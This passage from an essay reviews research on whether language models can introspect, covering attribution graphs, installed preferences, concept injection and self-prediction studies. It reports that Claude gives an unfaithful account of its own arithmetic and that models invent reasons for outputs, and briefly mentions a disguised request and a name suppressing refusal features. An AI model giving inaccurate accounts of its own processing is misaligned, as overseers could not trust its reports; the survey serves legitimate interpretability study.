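Because the method takes attention as given, a graph shows which information moved between words but not why. When Claude has to choose whether the Second World War ended in 1776, 1945 or 1865, the graph traces its answer to a feature for the correct option but doesn't show how the model recognised 1945 as correct. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) later extended the graphs to include an account of attention.

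Another gap is the corrections, which stand for parts of the computation that the features failed to capture and which nobody can interpret. In one graph, of a request disguised with scrambled spelling and capitals, corrections made up almost everything at the disguised words. The graphs also show only active features, so they can miss the reason for an answer, since a model sometimes gives one because a feature was switched off. For example, a familiar name can suppress the features that would make Claude decline to answer.

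The substitute may also produce the same output through a different mechanism. Without corrections, the best substitute for a small test model chose the same next word as the original only half the time on prompts that excluded the easiest cases. Corrections make the outputs match exactly, but the mechanisms may still differ. When the researchers disturbed the original and the substitute in the same way, the effects were similar one layer later but grew less similar over further layers.

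The ground truth for Claude's self-report is therefore an interpretation of a simplified copy of the model, whose parts people have named and grouped. The interpretation is far from arbitrary, since experiments on the original model could have contradicted it. But a graph is better evidence that a path exists than that no other path does, and the corrections could in principle include a carrying step. I think there is good evidence that Claude's account of this sum is unfaithful, but one sum can't show how often a model's accounts of itself are wrong.

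### Installing preferences

Researchers can avoid some of this uncertainty by putting a fact into the model themselves and then asking about it. If the model reports the fact correctly, it may have some limited access to its own states, or it may have worked out a likely answer, as an outsider could. A good experiment therefore uses a fact that an outsider couldn't guess.

Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, used random preferences. They trained OpenAI's GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini to make choices for 100 characters, such as Macbeth buying a flat. Each option had five attributes, and each attribute had a random weight between −100 and 100. The character always preferred the option with the higher value of

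$$U(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{5} w_i x_i,$$

where $w_i$ is the weight of an attribute and $x_i$ is the option's score on it, from 0 to 1.

Suppose that Macbeth gives ceiling height a weight of 80 and walkability a weight of −20, leaving aside the other three attributes. Flat A scores 0.9 for ceiling height and 0.5 for walkability, so its value is 72 − 10 = 62. Flat B scores 0.4 and 0.1, so its value is 32 − 2 = 30, and Macbeth chooses A. The models were given 50 such choices per character but never the weights.

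Plunkett and colleagues then had the models make new choices and calculated which weights best explained them. In separate conversations, they asked the models how heavily they were weighting each attribute. The models couldn't look back at their own choices, and common sense was no help, because Macbeth was as likely to prefer low ceilings as high ones. The results are correlations, where 1 means a perfect match and 0 means no relationship:

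| Comparison | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| Weights behind the model's choices and installed weights | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| Reported weights and weights behind its choices | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| The same, with reports from the original model | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| The same, after training on accurate reports | 0.74 | 0.75 |

The third row is the control for guessing. The original models, which had never learned these preferences, could hardly predict them. For the last row, the researchers gave the models the correct weights for half the characters and tested them on the other half. A correlation of 0.54 means the reports account for about 29% of the variation in the weights, and 0.75 means about 56%. The highest correlation that Plunkett and colleagues know of for people is about 0.80.

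This is good evidence that the models weren't guessing from general knowledge. It doesn't show that their reports came from introspection, and Plunkett and colleagues don't claim that it does. Training a model to choose low ceilings may also have trained it to say that it likes them. The report would then be accurate without depending on the process that produced the choices.

### Do the choice and the report share a cause?

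Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, looked for that dependence. They call it "grounding" and require both grounding and accuracy for introspection. They repeated the experiment with Qwen3 models, whose internals can be inspected, without training them to report.

The largest model, with 32 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), learned to choose well long before it learned to report accurately. Early in training, its choices already had a correlation of 0.82 with the installed weights, but its reports had a correlation of only 0.25 with its choices. These correlations later rose to 0.92 and 0.83. Smaller models learned to choose about as well but never to report accurately, and some tended to report the opposite of their real preferences.

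The change seems to depend on where the model stores the preferences. The version that reported them accurately stored them five or six layers earlier. Atkinson and colleagues suspect that the parts of the model that put things into words can only use information stored early enough. To test this, they took a 14-billion-parameter model that normally failed to report its preferences and trained only the first 10, 15 or 20 of its 40 layers. Its reports became markedly more accurate.

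They then built 32 pairs of models. Both models in a pair made good choices for the same character, but only one reported its preferences accurately. For each model, they measured how much each part of the newly trained component contributed to choosing and to reporting, and compared the two patterns. On a scale where 1 means identical patterns and 0 means unrelated ones, the models that reported accurately averaged 0.34 and the others 0.08. The comparison doesn't require anyone to read the reports, so it might help when nobody can check a model's claims.

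This supports the first reading, at least for these models, because it suggests that the same stored preference influences both the choice and the report. But all 32 accurate models were built on the later stage of training and all 32 inaccurate ones on the earlier stage, so the measure may partly reflect how long the underlying model had trained. A stronger test would include accurate and inaccurate models from the same stage.

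The models may also have stored a fact about a character that both tasks use. Such a shared cause isn't quite the same as watching a decision happen. A person can know that they dislike low ceilings, and choose accordingly, without observing how they weigh up a particular flat.

### Inserting a concept

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, asked whether a model can report what is happening inside it at that moment, rather than a lasting feature such as a preference. He recorded a model's internal activity when it was about to discuss a word, such as "dust", and subtracted its average activity for other words. The difference is a pattern that represents dust. He then told the model that researchers might inject a "thought" into its activity, asked whether it detected one, and added the pattern while it answered.

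A trial counted as a success only if the model gave a coherent answer, named the right concept, and reported noticing the insertion before mentioning the word. The order matters because a model that has already mentioned dust, for example, could infer from its own output that something was wrong.

Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two best models in the study, succeeded in about 20% of trials at the most effective layer and strength. It never reported an inserted thought in 100 trials without one, so its true rate of false alarms is probably below 3%. Naming the right word by luck would be very unlikely. Lindsey also tried several other explanations:

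- The insertion might push the model towards saying yes. He inserted the same patterns during unrelated questions to which it normally answers no, and it didn't say yes more often.
- The model might claim to detect a thought just to have an excuse to mention the word. He invited it to talk about any concept it liked if it detected nothing, and the success rate was still 18%.
- Any disturbance might do. Random patterns had to be much stronger before the model noticed them at all, and even then it reported only 9 in 100.

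The model's failures show that the ability is narrow. It did not notice weak patterns, and strong ones took over its answer. In one trial with "ocean" inserted, the model denied detecting anything but added that the ocean remained calm. Lindsey stresses that the model usually fails, and that it may be inventing its vivid descriptions of what an insertion feels like.

In another of his experiments, which was closer to ordinary use, he made the model answer with an unrelated word, such as "bread", and then asked whether it had meant to. Normally the model said the word was an accident. It more often said the word was intentional if he had inserted the pattern for bread into its activity before the word appeared. Inserting the pattern afterwards had no such effect. This suggests that the model's judgement of its intentions depends partly on its earlier internal state and not just on the text.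 However, the model also made up reasons for having thought of bread, much as people defended photographs they hadn't chosen.

### Noticing that something is unusual

In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) think that these results show less than they seem to. In Lindsey's experiment, "someone altered my activity" and "something is unusual" are true in exactly the same trials. They therefore added trials in which the wording of the prompt, rather than a change to the model's activity, pushed the model towards a concept. Four models with publicly available weights often mistook these trials for insertions, even when told to distinguish the two.

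Singh and colleagues argue that for a model to introspect in the strong sense, its report must depend on an internal state, and the model must also represent that state as its own. They contrast this with a program that prints "my activations were altered" whenever a number gets too large. The program's reports would be accurate, and the alteration would cause them, but few people would call this introspection.

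They couldn't test Claude, so their result doesn't settle what Opus 4.1 does. But its 20% success rate may have a similarly modest explanation. An inserted pattern could trigger a general signal that something is unusual and also make the model more likely to say the word the pattern represents. A model that reported something unusual and then said whichever word had become most likely would pass Lindsey's test.

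According to Singh and colleagues, *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) found that models can detect that a concept has been inserted without being able to identify it. This is consistent with a mechanism that works like an alarm, signaling that something has happened but not what. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) scores detection and identification separately.

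Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, tested how hard it is to notice an insertion. They gave OLMo 3 32B, an open model, nine numbered sentences and disturbed its activity during one of them. The model had to identify that sentence, and it was right 89.6% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing. A simple classifier that used the model's activity was right 99.1% of the time.

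The classifier even reached 37% on an untrained version of the model with random weights. That network had learned nothing, so the disturbance must leave a trace just by passing through it. The disturbance was also four times as large as the model's typical activity. When Rubin and colleagues applied it at a later layer, the trained model's accuracy fell to 37.7%. Locating a large, artificial disturbance may therefore require little more than detecting an obvious signal. The results don't show that the model uses the same signal as the classifier, and Rubin and colleagues don't think the results rule out introspection.

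### Does a model know itself better than an outsider does?

In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model's predictions about itself rely only on facts that another model could learn. They trained one model to predict features of its own answers, such as the second letter or whether a number would be even. They then trained a second model on the same facts about the first. If self-prediction relies only on those facts, the second model should predict the first model's answers equally well.

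Llama 70B and GPT-4o each predicted their own answers on new tasks better than the other model did. Llama correctly predicted its own answers 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, generally the more capable model, predicted Llama's answers 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o predicted its own answers 49.4% of the time, and Llama predicted GPT-4o's 36.6% of the time. More examples didn't close the gap. When further training changed GPT-4o's behaviour, its predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7%, although nobody had given it new facts about itself.

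Binder and colleagues suggest that the models simulate themselves. A model asked for the second letter of its continuation of "Near the summits of Mount" might internally produce "Fuji" and then read off the "u". This gives it an advantage over outsiders only in predicting what it would answer. Ines could predict that she would write 3/4 for 36/64 by silently doing the exercise, and still mistakenly believe she had divided by a common factor.

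The idea would also explain where self-prediction failed. Models couldn't predict the main character of a story or the sentiment of a film review they would write, perhaps because such answers are too long to simulate in one step. They also had no advantage over other models in predicting whether a challenge such as "Are you sure?" would change their answer. Llama predicted this correctly about itself 74.5% of the time, and GPT-4o predicted it correctly about Llama 76.5% of the time.

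Another objection applies even where self-prediction works. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025), by Song, Hu and Mahowald, points out that differences between two models could give one an advantage in predicting itself without any introspection. A model is more similar to itself than to any other model, so its guesses about "a system like me" are more likely to be accurate. Lindsey reports that Song and colleagues found no advantage beyond what this similarity would explain.

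The same objection applies to Mayne and colleagues' finding that models' own explanations predict their behaviour slightly better than outsiders' explanations do. If a model invents a plausible reason, it draws on the same associations that shaped its decision, so the reason may fit fairly well. The advantage could therefore come from self-knowledge but doesn't require it. A closely related model would be a better outsider to compare against than one from a different family.

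Singh and colleagues re-examined an experiment in which Llama models learned to predict labels that researchers had derived from the models' internal activity. Simple classifiers that saw only the words of the input, with no information about the models, did at least as well. When the labels were unrelated to the meaning of the sentences, the models did little better than they would have by always choosing the more common label. The models could therefore have made their original predictions from the input text, without any knowledge of their own activity.

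### From installed facts to ordinary ones

A user usually wants to know about something that nobody installed, such as why a model refused a loan. Plunkett and colleagues tested whether training carries over to such cases. They gave their models 100 new characters with no installed preferences, so the models relied on their existing ideas about what someone like Jean Valjean would want in a breakfast cereal. Before the models were trained to report their weights, the correlation between reported and actual weights was 0.46 for GPT-4o and 0.40 for GPT-4o mini. After training on the characters with random weights, the correlations rose to 0.71 and 0.70.

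This is the best evidence here that success on installed facts can carry over, but it is weaker than the evidence for the installed weights themselves. Ordinary preferences are often predictable, so an outsider could also guess them fairly well. Training on random weights can't have taught the models what people usually like, but it might have taught them to use the scale better, for instance by giving more negative weights. That could raise the correlation without giving the models better access to the decision. Asking another model with the same training to guess the weights would help to distinguish better use of the scale from better access. The new task still involves weighing attributes, and Plunkett and colleagues haven't tested whether the benefit extends to a different kind of process.

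Other results suggest that models' self-knowledge may not extend very far. Binder and colleagues found that training models to predict their own behavior didn't consistently improve their performance on most other tests of self-knowledge. When Lindsey inserted a concept into a model without first explaining the experiment, and just asked whether it was experiencing anything unusual, only two of 50 answers suggested that it had noticed the concept. These models are fairly old, and current ones may do better, since the most capable models did best in Lindsey's tests.

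Unlike ordinary processing, inserted concepts are also out of place, so a model could detect them as unusual activity. The same method would detect nothing when Claude adds 36 and 59, because the path that computes the last digit is working normally. The model would still have to describe that calculation.

Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, used the results of interpretability tools as reference answers to teach models to describe what their features represent, how parts of their internal activity affect one another, and which words in the input influenced an output. After training on tens of thousands of examples, the models could answer new questions of these kinds to some extent. A model generally learned to explain itself better than another model learned to explain it, even when the other was much more capable.

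This is evidence that a model has access to its own computations, rather than to an inserted disturbance, and that training can improve this access. But the similarity objection still applies, because a model's own features may be easier for it to interpret for the same reason that its own answers are easier for it to guess. The reference answers also include the tools' mistakes, so if a tool misses a carrying step, a model trained on its output will learn to leave that step out.

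A good test of a model with such training would be to leave arithmetic out of the training examples, then ask the model how it added 36 and 59. If it described an estimate and a last digit, the researchers could check its account by making the change that separates 85 from 95. They could then alter the model so that it did carry the 1, and ask again. A model that had only learned a new standard explanation of how language models add would give the same explanation both times.
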